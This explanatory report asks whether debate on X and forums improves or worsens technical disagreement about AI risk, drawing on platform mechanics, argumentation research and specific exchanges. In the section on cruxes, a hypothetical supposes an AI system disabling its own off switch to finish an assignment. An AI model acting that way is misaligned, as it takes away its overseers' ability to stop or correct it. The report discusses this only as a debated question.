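# Whether social media debate improves or degrades technical disagreement about AI risk

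## Who argues about AI risk online, and what a better argument would look like

Researchers disagree about whether advanced artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe, and they debate it largely on social media, mainly on X (Twitter until July 2023). Company researchers, academics, investors and bloggers argue there about new models and papers as they appear, and similar debates take place on Facebook, Bluesky and specialist forums. Some participants think these exchanges expose the real points of dispute and correct misreadings, while others think the platforms reward mockery and group loyalty and make people more fixed in their positions.

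This report is about technical disagreement, meaning disputes about what AI systems will do, how they will come to do it, and how soon. People who argue about AI also argue about policy and each other's motives, often all in the same thread. Evidence can bear directly on the technical questions, so it matters whether social media helps people use it.

In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned in a thread on X that explained his safety concerns. According to Axios' *Elon Musk's X is the AI community group chat* (2026), the post drew over 100 million views and, together with a colleague's estimate of a more than 10% chance that AI kills everyone within a decade, set off a wave of news coverage. Such reach is hard to predict. A similar resignation that February, by Mrinank Sharma of Anthropic's safeguards team, had an audience of roughly 1 million, according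 to Fortune (2026). Some critics disliked the attention and turned on safety advocates in general. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, complained that safety concerns had "completely hijacked" the month's conversation about AI.

Few people argue this way every day; Axios calls them a tiny subset of X's users. By contrast, *Memes > Doom*, an analysis of 25,000 videos on TikTok and YouTube, found that popular discussion of AI there centers on immediate, personal matters.

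### The groups and their labels

Safety researchers think advanced AI could plausibly cause serious harm, and they work to prevent it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that superintelligent AI would almost certainly cause human extinction. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose early work underlies modern neural networks, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about risk and put the odds of catastrophe at 10% to 20%. Hinton's view is closer to those of many people who reject the label "safety researcher" than to Yudkowsky's.

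Skeptics such as Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute think catastrophic risk is unlikely, remote or badly argued. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, set out another version of the skeptical case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI to transformative technologies such as electricity and the internet, and object to treating it as something like a separate species. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) found critics making their case in blogs, opinion pieces, X and LinkedIn, with hardly any scholarly work that develops it systematically. Anyone who wants to answer the skeptics therefore has to respond to public posts.

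Accelerationists want AI developed faster and regard most attempts to slow it as harmful. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote their best-known text, "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto", in 2023. Researchers concerned with present harms study bias, surveillance and the treatment of workers. They include Timnit Gebru, founder of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), and the linguist Emily Bender. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Bender (2026) argues that "AI" has never referred to a coherent set of technologies, since it covers protein-shape prediction, chess programs, face matching and chatbots. On that view, the question of whether "AI" will escape control is confused because the term doesn't identify a coherent set of technologies that could do so.

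*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares one text each from MIRI, Andreessen and DAIR. MIRI's text prioritizes survival, Andreessen's prioritizes growth, and DAIR's prioritizes the interests of marginalized communities, including the right to refuse a technology. The contrast is real, but one text per group cannot show how much the group's members differ.

People who argue about AI risk online differ a lot in their views. Morris (2026), in *VET*, sorts public talk about AI by three questions: whether AI is good or bad, how well it works, and how fast it is advancing. Some of her examples don't fit neatly into one category. She cites essays by Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic as AI hype, but also lists both men among the signers of a 2023 statement that ranked extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. She puts the psychologist Gary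 Marcus with Bender under "denial", but Marcus makes a narrower claim than Bender. He thinks the current technical approach will fail and that a different one, with explicit knowledge and logic built in, could do better.

People's positions also change. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call AI transformative, expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly and plan to measure progress towards AI that automates AI research. They are skeptical about how quickly institutions can absorb these changes, so a reader who takes "skeptic" to mean someone who believes AI doesn't work will misread them. They also point out that some of the AI industry's fiercest critics share its view that capabilities will decide everything.

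The fullest treatment of the labeling problem is *Views on AI aren't binary*, by Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024). They dispute the division of the debate into two opposing camps, "ethics" (present harms) and "alignment" (future loss of control). They trace the split to different estimates of how likely AI systems are to become uncontrollable, which lead to further disputes about urgency, money and whether the other side is arguing in good faith. But people also disagree about open-source models, the power of AI companies and whether intelligence can be quantified, and their combinations of views fit neither stereotype. The labels are also loaded, since using "safety" to mean only preventing extinction implies that a biased policing system is not a safety problem, even for the people it misjudges.

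### How a public thread works

A user of X who disagrees with a post can reply beneath it, but few people may see the reply. X's *About different types of posts* explains that a post beginning with someone's username appears only in the home timelines of people who follow both accounts. A repost shares the original unchanged with the reposter's followers, while a quote-post adds the poster's comment above it. X recommends reposting or quoting if users want all their followers to see a response. According to X's *How to Repost*, people who reply to a quote-post do not automatically bring the original author into the conversation.

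Suppose a safety researcher with 50,000 followers spots an error in a skeptic's post. A reply shows the correction to the skeptic and the readers they share. A quote-post can show it to all 50,000 followers, many of whom have never read the skeptic, and they can discuss it without the skeptic taking part. This makes quote-posts well suited to dunking, or quoting or answering someone to make them look foolish before an audience. Context is also easily lost, because the statement reaches new readers without the surrounding text, original audience or assumptions that gave it its meaning. But a quote-post can also bring a good correction to people who would otherwise have missed it. X lets authors limit who may reply, even partway through a conversation, though excluded readers can still quote. Mastodon, a smaller network, lets authors switch quoting off.

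Software then determines which posts each person sees. X's "For you" feed uses engagement ranking, which orders posts by the likes, replies and reposts they will probably attract rather than by time. Twitter published part of its code in 2023. According to one reading of it, reported by CSMaP, a research center at New York University, the system estimated the probability that a user would take each of several actions on a post, multiplied each probability by a weight and added up the results. If a repost had a weight of 1, a like had a weight of 0.5, a reply 27, and a reply that the author answered 75.

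In a hypothetical example, a careful explanation has a 10% chance of a like and a 0.1% chance of a reply, so it scores 0.10 × 0.5 + 0.001 × 27, or about 0.08. A provocation with a 2% chance of each scores 0.02 × 0.5 + 0.02 × 27, or 0.55, and ranks far higher. A reply counted the same whether it was a counterexample or an insult. Those weights are now out of date. PPC Land, a trade publication, dates the release of X's current ranking code, built on a model from the company's own Grok AI, to January 2026. Experiments can test whether such ranking makes feeds more hostile in practice.

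Ranking also shows people many posts from accounts they don't follow. In *Twitter Thoughts For You*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports that Jonathan Stray checked his own feed and found that only 16% of the posts came from accounts he followed. Two others got 5% and 11%, and Mowshowitz got 27%. Twitter had put the figure at around 50% in 2023. Four feeds are weak evidence about everyone's, but all four were well below half. A writer on X cannot assume that readers know anything about earlier posts.

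Facebook comments appear under the post they answer, which keeps the argument in one place. The author usually sees them, and much of the audience already knows the author. Comments can also be long. Forums with voting also show what readers think of a comment. On LessWrong, where many safety researchers write, readers vote separately on whether a comment is worth reading and whether they agree with it. The agreement votes show disagreement, which a count of likes does not. One user, no77e, saw that people disagreed with a comment and asked what they were disagreeing with.

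### Who is visible

In *AI discourse analyzed (we looked at essays, Twitter, Bluesky, Truth Social)*, Brooks and Dupuis (2025) tried to map the influential people in this argument. Brooks began with about 50 hand-picked accounts on X and followed the links between accounts to find more. He ranked them with a method like PageRank, Google's original way of ranking web pages. An account scored highly if other high-scoring accounts followed it. An AI model checked that each account discussed AI. He then collected about 400,000 posts from the top 740 or so accounts, had AI summarize each person's views, and grouped the summaries.

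Five groups emerged, which differ from the usual four. Safety researchers split into those who think good institutions and testing can make powerful AI safe, and those who expect superintelligence to kill everyone by default and want an international moratorium. People who favor faster development also split, into those who want to build ever larger systems and those who mainly want AI to be open to everyone. People who doubt the technology and critics of its present harms formed a single group, though many descriptions separate them.

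The map is only a rough measure of standing among insiders. Brooks chose the starting accounts for what he considered high-quality discussion, so his taste affected the rest of the map. He removed organizations and anyone with over 300,000 followers, which excludes many of the people the public is most likely to encounter. Experts who seldom post barely appear. The grouping relies on AI summaries, with no reported manual check.

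The same project compared posts about AI on Bluesky, as a stand-in for the American left, with posts on Truth Social, as a stand-in for the right. Dupuis found that Bluesky users mostly ridiculed safety concerns, while some Truth Social users cited Yudkowsky in good faith. The headline figure, that 64% of claims on Bluesky were "very negative" about AI, is less trustworthy because the accompanying graph, as a reader pointed out, seemed to show 64% as only somewhat negative. Dupuis conceded that the work was "fairly low-effort and exploratory", but stood by the finding that Bluesky had almost nothing positive to say about AI. Even if only that finding holds, someone who saw the debate only on Bluesky would get a distorted impression of who takes the risk seriously.

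### Cruxes

A crux is a belief that a person could not change without also changing their mind about the larger question. Suppose two researchers, Ana and Ben, disagree about whether an advanced AI would resist being switched off. Ana says it would, because a system that is off cannot finish its task, so almost any goal gives it a reason to keep running. Ben says it would not, because resistance requires a survival instinct, which engineers have no reason to build.

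Neither Ana's nor Ben's answer about the off switch depends on whether chatbots understand language, though both may care about that question and could spend a week arguing about it. A better question for Ben is what he would think if a system with no built-in survival instinct disabled its off switch just to complete an assignment. If he says that would change his mind, they have found his crux and can design a test. If he says he would blame it on a flaw in that one system, his crux is something else, perhaps whether engineers would catch such flaws in time. Ana's crux may be different, so a point that changes one person's mind may not change the other's.

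### Two kinds of polarization

Arguments can also drive people apart in two ways that are easy to confuse. In issue polarization, opinions move towards opposite extremes. In affective polarization, people come to dislike and distrust the other side more, whether or not opinions move. Suppose one group puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5% and another puts it at 30%. If a year of argument moves them to 1% and 60% but they stay on good terms, they have polarized only on the issue, which might even be reasonable if they saw different evidence. If the estimates stay the same but each group now thinks the other is dishonest, the polarization is affective, and both groups will find it harder to learn from each other.

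Bristow and colleagues worry about a related process, ideological sorting, in which opinions are forced into mutually exclusive bundles. Sorting leaves fewer of what they call surprising validators, people who openly agree with the other side on some point and so help each side understand the other.

### Five tests of an exchange

"Better" can mean several things in an argument like this one, and five questions keep them apart.

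- Does the exchange identify the crux? By the end, a reader should be able to name a claim on which the larger dispute turns for at least one participant.
- Does it correct misreadings? Someone who had the other side's view wrong should be able to restate it in a form the other side accepts.
- Do beliefs change in response to reasons? Going quiet under a pile of hostile replies doesn't count, and neither does a change of mind that follows the crowd. A small shift in someone's estimate does count, if an argument produced it.
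- Do informed people keep taking part? An argument that drives out those who know most will be poorer the next time.
- Do onlookers come away with an accurate picture, of the evidence and also of who believes what and how confidently?

An exchange can clarify a disagreement and still drive a participant away. If Ana quotes Ben's post, identifies his hidden assumption exactly and adds a joke at his expense, thousands of readers may learn where the dispute lies, but Ben may decide never to discuss the subject in public again. A courteous exchange can also fail if it keeps everyone in the discussion but never addresses the crux. A thread that changes neither participant's mind may still do some good, because silent readers far outnumber the people arguing and some of them are undecided.

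## The case that public exchange improves the argument

In June 2024 Bird Concept, a LessWrong user, proposed that the forum's readers could improve the public argument about AI by joining it on X. The post, "Two easy things that maybe Just Work to improve AI discourse", received 191 points from readers' votes and 35 comments, some enthusiastic and some hostile. One supporter welcomed the plan as the first way to contribute to AI safety that large numbers of the forum's ordinary readers could use.

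The plan only works if the argument involves a small number of people. About 125 million people use X's mobile app each day, according to Axios, but few of them argue about AI. A few hundred careful newcomers could make up a noticeable share of the people discussing a new AI paper, though they would make no difference to a national argument about immigration.

In a 2019 discussion on LessWrong, one user defended telling the truth in public about what you believe and why, because strangers can then learn from the arguments that actually convinced you and combine them with their own knowledge. The user added that the wider the audience, the more you should expect some readers to know things you don't.

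### Four ways it could help

Public platforms let people who share no other venue answer each other. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes years of safety discussion behind closed doors, among researchers, executives and the policymakers they could reach. Meanwhile, the field's critics talked elsewhere. *20 critiques of AI safety that I found on Twitter*, a LessWrong post, collects screenshots of attacks on the field. Its author thought many of them were poorly reasoned, but warned that such posts circulate widely among researchers who work on making AI more capable. If nobody who understands the safety case replies, those researchers see only the attack. The safety side can also learn from its critics, and one reader of the collection found a criticism in it "pretty compelling". On a shared platform, the two sides can respond to each other directly, as the AI researchers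 Yann LeCun and Stuart Russell did in a 2019 Facebook thread.

A large audience may also include someone who can spot a wrong premise or supply a missing fact. In October 2025 the mathematician Mark Sellke wrote on X that OpenAI's GPT-5 had identified ten problems "listed as open" on a website that tracks questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* recounts that Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice president, then announced that GPT-5 had solved ten "previously unsolved" problems. The Decoder points out that this suggested the model had produced the proofs independently. That would have mattered to anyone estimating how soon AI could do original research. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website, replied on X that the claim was "a dramatic misrepresentation". GPT-5 had found existing solutions in papers that Bloom had not known about.

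The objections came within hours, according to Marcus. By the next day another OpenAI researcher had deleted a similar post, which 100,000 people had viewed. Weil deleted his too. The mistake was about what "open" meant on one website, and Bloom was best placed to explain it. But some of the coverage then introduced a new error. Olson (2025), in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, wrote that the model had scraped answers off the internet and "regurgitated them as its own", whereas Bloom's complaint was about how people at OpenAI had described the result.

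Someone who misstates an opponent's view in public also risks looking careless, because the opponent or any reader can quote the original words. That risk is much smaller in a private conversation where the opponent is absent. In 2023, Melanie Mitchell took the skeptical side in a Munk Debate, a staged public debate, on whether AI threatens human survival. Afterwards a commenter on *Munk AI debate confusions and possible cruxes*, an online forum post, suggested that Mitchell either didn't know the key arguments or refused to engage with them. Another commenter replied that she certainly knew about the orthogonality thesis, the claim that a highly intelligent system could have almost any goal, and linked to an article of hers and a Twitter thread in which the two of them had discussed it. The thread showed that Mitchell knew the argument, though not whether she was right about it.

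Finally, onlookers can learn what is in dispute even if the disputants never agree. In the comments on *AI Safety Needs To Get Serious About Chinese Political Culture*, one commenter warned that loudly saying the United States has no option but to race China to advanced AI might help to start the race. Another replied that people who hold this view should "openly express their models", because others can then argue about whether the models are true. A reader who follows that argument learns which assumptions about China the case for racing depends on. If supporters of racing keep quiet, those assumptions may still guide their decisions, but outsiders can't examine them.

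### Why people judge other people's arguments well

All of this assumes that people can recognize a good argument from someone they disagree with. Mercier and Sperber's argumentative theory, presented in *Why do humans reason?* (2011), gives a reason to think they can. It holds that humans evolved the ability to reason mainly to persuade others and to evaluate others' attempts at persuasion. Listeners gain a lot from communication, but it also exposes them to lies and mistakes, so they check what they hear against what they already believe and how far they trust the speaker. A speaker they don't fully trust can still convince them by starting from premises they accept and showing that the conclusion follows, and the listeners then have to judge whether it does.

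If reasoning evolved for this purpose, people should be biased when they produce arguments and much better at evaluating someone else's. A person who wants to persuade has little use for evidence against their own claim and can leave opponents to find it. Mercier and Sperber therefore see confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favor evidence for one's existing views, as a normal part of arguing. It does little harm in a group whose members disagree, because each person looks hard for arguments on one side and the others test them. In one experiment they cite, mock jurors chose a verdict and then heard a different one, and nearly all could find arguments against the second verdict. People in similar studies mostly failed to anticipate objections to their own views.

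Groups have done much better than individuals on a logic puzzle called the Wason selection task. In one version, four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People are asked which cards they must turn over to test the rule that every card with a vowel has an even number on its other side. Most choose A and 4. The right answer is A and 7, because an odd number behind the A or a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule, while nothing behind the 4 could. About 10% of people get this right alone, but Mercier and Sperber report that groups have reached 80%. *Social Reasoning in Machines* (2026) gives a range of 70% to 80% for groups in which at least one member has the correct insight.

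Transcripts of the discussions suggest that group members were persuaded by arguments rather than deferring to whoever seemed cleverest. Most changed their answer only after someone had thoroughly convinced them that it was wrong. Psychologists use the term "truth wins" for this pattern, in which one person who understands the problem can convince the rest.

Karadzhov, Vlachos and Stafford (2024), in *The effect of diversity on group decision-making*, found a smaller benefit in a larger sample. They analyzed 500 online discussions of the same puzzle, in groups of two to five. Each person earned a quarter of a point for every card they rightly chose or rightly left alone. The average score rose from 0.59 before discussion to 0.72 after, or about half a card per person, and 64% of groups improved. In 44% of the groups where somebody finished with the right answer, nobody had started with it,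 so the discussions did more than spread a solution one member already had.

Groups that began with more varied answers gained more. Once the researchers took that variety into account, group size made no detectable difference. If the same holds on X, a few readers with varied assumptions may help a writer more than a million who share the same ones.

*What is the Function of Reasoning?*, a philosophical critique, rejects Mercier and Sperber's premise that getting other people to believe whatever you already believe is an evolutionary advantage. This is a serious objection to their account of why reasoning evolved. But the case for public debate relies mainly on evidence of how groups perform, and that evidence would stand even if the evolutionary account were wrong.

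### Whether a public thread meets the conditions

The card puzzle has an answer that people can readily accept once someone explains it. Mercier and Sperber limit their claim about groups to problems of this kind and describe the results for group tasks in general as very mixed. Bloom's correction is similar to the puzzle because anyone could look up the papers. The chance that AI causes a catastrophe is different, since no participant can demonstrate the right number. Many smaller questions in the dispute are closer to the puzzle, such as what a paper claims or whether a conclusion follows from its premises. The experiments give good reason to expect progress on those questions, but much weaker reason to expect agreement on the overall risk.

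Karadzhov and colleagues note that groups also do better when their members share a goal and exchange arguments. The discussions in their study averaged 28 messages among about three people. A thread on X can run much longer, but people can leave whenever they like, and almost nobody may see an excellent objection far down the thread. The participants may not share a goal either, because some people who argue about AI risk have spent years defending one answer and have more of their reputation at stake than people solving a card puzzle.

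Public threads seem well suited to bringing together people who disagree, but this depends on who replies to whom. If a skeptic quote-posts a safety researcher, most of the replies may come from other skeptics. Mercier and Sperber predict that members of a like-minded group will give each other more reasons for their shared view, hear no objections and become more confident. When group members disagree, discussion often brings their views closer together. A safety researcher who replies directly to the skeptic could therefore have the opposite effect from one who quotes the skeptic to friendly followers.

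Even a checkable answer may not settle a public dispute. X's Community Notes program lets users write corrections, which appear on a post only if raters who usually disagree both find them helpful. DiResta (2026), in *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*, describes a false claim that a conservative candidate had received none of 24,000 newly counted votes. One post about it got 4.6 million views. Dozens of people wrote notes to correct the claim, but none of the notes reached consensus because the raters couldn't agree on verifiable facts. AI risk is less partisan than an election, so corrections may fare better there, but they could fail in the same way once people have split into opposing camps.

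The failure occurred despite users' interest in checking claims. Indicator's *Grok, is this true?* reports that between March and September 2025, users wrote 447,083 posts asking X's chatbot to check other posts. Software now writes many of the corrections too. Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes* reports that eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of all visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026. Such programs may be good at finding a missing source, but it is less clear that they can replace someone like Bloom, who knew how he had compiled his own list.

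### How supporters say to take part

People who favor taking part mostly advise against using X in the usual way. One supporter of Bird Concept's proposal recommended writing at length, reposting older work and not letting the account become the center of one's social life. The same commenter advised staying "reasonable and conciliatory" when opponents are nasty, saying "that's how you actually win". Another commenter suggested doing the thinking and writing offline and using X only to post the result. Even a determined opponent of the platform conceded that this approach was less harmful, because it avoids the rapid cycle of posting and approval.

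Another LessWrong user proposed that, to keep standards high, people should correct a bad argument against their opponents whenever they would have corrected the same argument against their own side. People who follow this rule become the surprising validators that Bristow and colleagues want more of. JWS, in *JWS's Shortform*, praised a Twitter user called Agustín for explaining complicated ideas clearly and staying calm with uncharitable critics.

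Academics who debate other subjects get similar advice. In Times Higher Education (2024), researchers who had studied about 98,000 scientists warned that political posts can damage a scientist's credibility. They recommended sharing research, engaging objectively and keeping personal and professional identities separate. Trish Greenhalgh, a professor of primary healthcare at Oxford who became well known on Twitter during the pandemic, sees taking part as a duty. "We have a responsibility as scientists to engage with citizens," she says in Times Higher Education's *Should academics quit Twitter?*

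A researcher who follows the advice to use X only for sharing work might post a link to a careful essay and never read the replies. This avoids the worst of the platform, but the researcher also misses any mistakes that readers point out. Researchers have to read and answer the replies to get the benefits that supporters describe.

### What this view predicts

The firmest prediction of this view is that public exchanges should correct misreadings faster than separate articles do, because the person who was misread can object immediately and other readers can check the original text. Public exchanges should also reveal cruxes, but less reliably, because someone has to keep asking until a participant names one.

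Changes of belief should be modest, and most common on narrow, checkable questions. They should also be more common among onlookers than among the people arguing, who are defending their own side. Onlookers should end up with a more accurate picture of the evidence and of who believes what, if corrections reach the people who saw the mistakes.

The weakest point of this view is that it depends on informed people continuing to take part but offers them little reason to. Bloom could correct a claim about his own website in a single post. A researcher who meets the same misreading every week from a different stranger has to spend far more effort for less result, and may sensibly decide to stop. Following the advice to stay calm and write at length takes even more effort, which is hardest for people with research to do.

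## The case that social media makes the argument worse

Other LessWrong users thought Bird Concept's plan would harm the people who followed it. One strongly advised against using X at all, especially for researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. This user thought alignment researchers need to think clearly more than almost anyone, and that X would damage their ability to do so.

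Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, said in a LessWrong exchange with another safety researcher, Alex Turner, that his impression of AI discussion on the platform was very negative "on all sides". He thought it mostly rewarded easy put-downs and increased polarization.

These complaints combine claims about the platform, the audience, and the person posting, and a remedy for one problem may do nothing for another. If X changed how it ranks posts, a researcher would still have to admit mistakes in front of thousands of followers.

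### Answering the weakest version

People who want to mock the other side have a reason to pick its worst argument. One LessWrong user advised safety advocates to ignore "Beff Jezos", the online name of the accelerationist Guillaume Verdon. The user thought that X encourages emotional, badly reasoned replies, which opponents later use to undermine better arguments.

The case against social media is mainly about the platform, since quote-posts and engagement ranking can both help mockery spread. X is also so large that anyone can find a foolish opponent there. One reader of *20 critiques of AI safety that I found on Twitter* expected that hundreds more such posts would exist no matter how good the field's reputation was, and could probably have found similar ones about Princess Diana. A collection of bad posts is therefore weak evidence about the skeptics' best arguments, but someone who reads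 twenty in a row may conclude that the skeptics have no better arguments.

Defenders of the platform can reply that weak arguments sometimes need an answer. The collection's author pointed out that some of the critics were influential. People exaggerate their opponents' views on forums too. A LessWrong user who posted about Dean Ball, a former Trump administration official who writes about AI, said that Ball totally ruled out AI wiping out humanity. Another user objected that Ball had called it "highly unlikely", and the first user corrected the comment. The forum didn't prevent the exaggeration, but it gave the other user room to challenge it in detail.

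### Conceding in front of followers

Speaking before an audience can make it harder to admit a mistake. Hubinger made this argument against Conjecture, an AI safety company that had offered to publicly debate AI risk with people who disagreed. Conjecture argued that public debates filter out weak arguments and force people to stay consistent or adjust their beliefs. Hubinger replied that such debates very rarely converge on the truth, because many things that sound good in a debate fail under careful analysis and speakers feel pressure to say whatever looks good. Conjecture wanted to stream the debates live and give priority to people with more reach or prominence, which would probably increase that pressure.

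Many people on X follow an account because they like its views. Suppose Ben has 40,000 followers who enjoy his skepticism, and Ana shows him that he has misread a paper. He could admit the mistake in a private message with little embarrassment, but on X his followers would see the admission and his opponents could quote it as a defeat, so he may prefer to change the subject. An audience can also change the purpose of a reply, even without hostility. One LessWrong user who often answers people on X admitted writing more to convince onlookers or correct the record than to talk with the other person. The user found this a bit sad, but thought it improved public debate overall.

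Aine Mahon, who studies education at University College Dublin, told Times Higher Education in *Has Academic Twitter found its voice again?* (2026) that X brings colleagues, journalists, trolls and institutions together in one feed. She thinks this makes people defend themselves and manage their reputations when they should be revising their ideas.

But an audience can also make it harder to stand by a mistake, as Weil found when he deleted his post about GPT-5 and the Erdős problems. People also perform for audiences outside X. Turner complained that people in comment sections, including LessWrong's, work hard to avoid looking wrong and forget to look for the truth. An analysis of the 2023 Munk Debate found that all four debaters and the moderator kept drifting from whether AI threatens human survival to which policies would be good. A questioner at a conference can try to impress the room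 by making the speaker look bad. In peer review, an anonymous referee can dismiss a paper on a misreading without risking their own reputation. These examples weaken the claim that X is uniquely bad, but they support the broader claim that people argue less honestly when they have something to lose by conceding.

### Losing the hedges

Short posts tend to leave out assumptions and qualifications, a problem with the platform that remains even when everyone is polite. In *So8res shortform feed*, Nate Soares, who leads MIRI, refused to drop distinctions from his wording just to avoid odd phrasing, and joked that he might one day learn to "cram an idea into a tweet".

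Rob Bensinger, who works on communications at MIRI, posted that effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good, had probably reduced the risk from AI on balance, though he was highly uncertain. When somebody asked what the bad parts were, he strongly criticized the movement's ties to Anthropic. Anyone who saw only that reply could mistake it for his overall verdict. He later called his original post "sloppy" and wrote a longer one to explain that he was not disowning the movement.

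Bensinger has also misread someone else. In 2025 the philosopher William MacAskill posted on X a short, critical review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Soares. Bensinger took the review to mean that MacAskill was fairly relaxed about AI and thought the leading companies were sensible. This summary shocked Buck Shlegeris, another safety researcher, who contacted Bensinger privately. In their conversation, which Bensinger later published, Shlegeris said that, as he understood it, MacAskill put the chance of an AI takeover at perhaps 5%, considered that risk unacceptably high and thought the companies were reckless.

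MacAskill confirmed in a comment on *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that Bensinger had misunderstood him, and conceded that he had worded one sentence poorly. He also sympathized somewhat with the complaint that his review lacked a sense of alarm, since many readers didn't know his broader views. According to Bensinger, over 100,000 people had seen the review.

The review did contain the missing qualification, so the format is not to blame for all of this. MacAskill had called the risk of AI takeover "enormously important". Bensinger said the line hadn't stood out to him, partly because he remembered MacAskill as unusually optimistic. Shlegeris also asked AI models to compare the summary with the review, and they rated the summary unfair based on the text alone. A longer review might have helped, but readers who expect a certain opinion can miss contrary evidence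 in a text of any length.

Turner's experience is also evidence that short written exchanges can change minds. Hubinger had argued that nobody should expect a brief comment thread to change a view that someone had spent years forming. Turner answered that in early 2022 he had taken two weeks to abandon his whole approach to alignment, which he had spent four years thinking through. The arguments that persuaded him came from another researcher, Quintin Pope, mostly in comments on shared documents. Such comments are short, but they sit beside the full text and have few readers, so the example suggests that missing context and an audience matter more than length.

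### Learning to think in slogans

The LessWrong user who advised everyone to stay off X was most worried about its effect on regular users, who post, win approval and post again in a fast loop. In time, the user argued, their thoughts become more like tweets: short, vague, reactive and concerned with status. The user also argued that they start to treat disagreements as fights between enemies and stop looking for mistakes to correct. If this is true, these habits also damage their research.

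Supporters of Bird Concept's plan replied that few LessWrong readers are alignment researchers, and that many of the others already waste some time online. The critic answered that the crux was the effect on habits of thought, not the time spent, and that this effect would also apply to readers who weren't researchers. To change the critic's mind, someone would have to show that regular users think as well as they did before.

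Nobody in the discussion offered evidence of that kind. One participant didn't expect to be much affected, but this is weak reassurance because people may not notice their own thinking getting worse. The critic's evidence is also weak. If frequent posters think in slogans, the platform may have caused this, or it may attract people who already did. A fair test would follow the same people before and after they joined or left.

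Comparing one writer's work on two platforms comes a little closer to isolating the platform's effect. A LessWrong reader said that Yudkowsky's long essays had taught them interesting ideas, while his posts on X left them frustrated and angry at other groups. That suggests a difference in what he writes or in which posts the feed selects, but not that X has changed how he thinks. Another user pointed out that some of his posts on X take a lot of effort and later appear on LessWrong as essays.

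### Careful people leaving

If arguing on X is unpleasant and unproductive, people with better things to do will stop. One LessWrong user had blocked X for more than half of the previous two years but still visited occasionally to read people they respected. The user usually found those people responding to low-quality arguments from opponents who seemed to have picked their positions for political reasons. Each careful person who leaves makes the discussion worse for those who remain, which gives them more reason to leave too.

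A hostile argument on Twitter led Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, to announce that he was leaving the site (Synced, 2020). A program that sharpens blurry photographs had turned a picture of Barack Obama into a white man. Another academic said this illustrated the dangers of bias in AI, and the argument began when LeCun blamed the program's training data. He later returned to Twitter, and by 2023 he was arguing about AI risk there.

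Andy Tattersall, a research communications consultant, told Times Higher Education that more than half of UK universities no longer actively use X, although some have over 100,000 followers there. That figure is a poor guide to AI researchers, who have much more to lose by leaving because so much of their field's discussion happens on X. Axios reports that researchers at Chinese laboratories also use it to reach readers abroad. People also leave for reasons that have little to do with the quality of debate. When Gary Marcus stopped posting on X, his readers mostly congratulated him for rejecting its owner, Elon Musk, and hardly mentioned whether anyone had learned from arguing there.

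People who leave may also miss criticism they need. Tanya De Grunwald, a podcast host quoted by Times Higher Education, said that the "toxic debate" on X includes some critics worth listening to, and that her own side had become more of an echo chamber by retreating.

Forums can also drive experts away. In *Arguing about LessWrong's engagement*, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a computer scientist who works on alignment, describes a theorist who posted a result of the form "if x, then y" on LessWrong. Commenters kept objecting that x was false. Hadfield-Menell thinks they missed the point, because working out what follows from an unrealistic assumption is a normal way to develop a theory. The theorist asked him what the point of engaging was and, as far as Hadfield-Menell could tell, never worked on alignment again.

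### Discourse impairment

Poor debate about AI risk could itself make a catastrophe more likely. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) uses the term "discourse impairment" for a situation in which people and institutions fail to assess and address existential risks from AI because they have trouble communicating about them. It lists this among the social conditions that could lead to disaster, alongside unsafe races to develop AI. *ARCHES* doesn't discuss social media, but two of the causes it describes are easy to recognize there.

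The first cause is alarmism. If people raise too many alarms that turn out to be unreasonable, others stop listening. The second is politicization, in which views about AI safety become tightly linked to political ideologies, as views about climate change have in the United States. People can then guess someone's opinion from their politics, and changing that opinion starts to look like changing sides. Critch and Krueger also mention two causes that have less to do with X: researchers may withhold information they consider too dangerous to share, and listeners may dismiss the subject as science fiction.

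All four make collective decisions worse and give individuals fewer chances to improve their judgment by talking to others. As a remedy, Critch and Krueger suggest checking whether AI researchers feel comfortable stating their views honestly, and whether public opinion matches expert opinion.

Social media can spread a warning widely without adding evidence for it. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet when so many others didn't?*, compares Coxon's resignation post to a nearly identical one from 2024 by Jan Leike of OpenAI, which got 6.1 million views, a small fraction of what Coxon's got. He suggests that Coxon's post may have set off an "availability cascade", in which a claim seems more plausible the more often people encounter it. True warnings can spread this way as easily as false ones, so the number of views is not evidence for or against Coxon's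 claims.

The same episode is some reason to doubt that X has already politicized the subject. Within about 48 hours, the Republican senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell", and Bernie Sanders, on the left, was working on legislation to pause AI development. The episode also shows why a researcher might accept the platform's faults. Hubinger was the colleague who backed Coxon on X by giving his own estimate of the odds of extinction, and Critch and Krueger want researchers to feel able to say such things openly. They also cite evidence that climate scientists may understate risks to avoid seeming alarmist, so too much fear of alarmism could also mislead the public.

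### What this view predicts

Exchanges on social media are likely to miss the crux of a disagreement, because people answer the weakest version of a view and short posts omit the assumptions it depends on. Misreadings are also likely to spread further than their corrections. When someone does clear one up, it will probably often be in a private conversation that becomes public later, as happened with Bensinger and Shlegeris.

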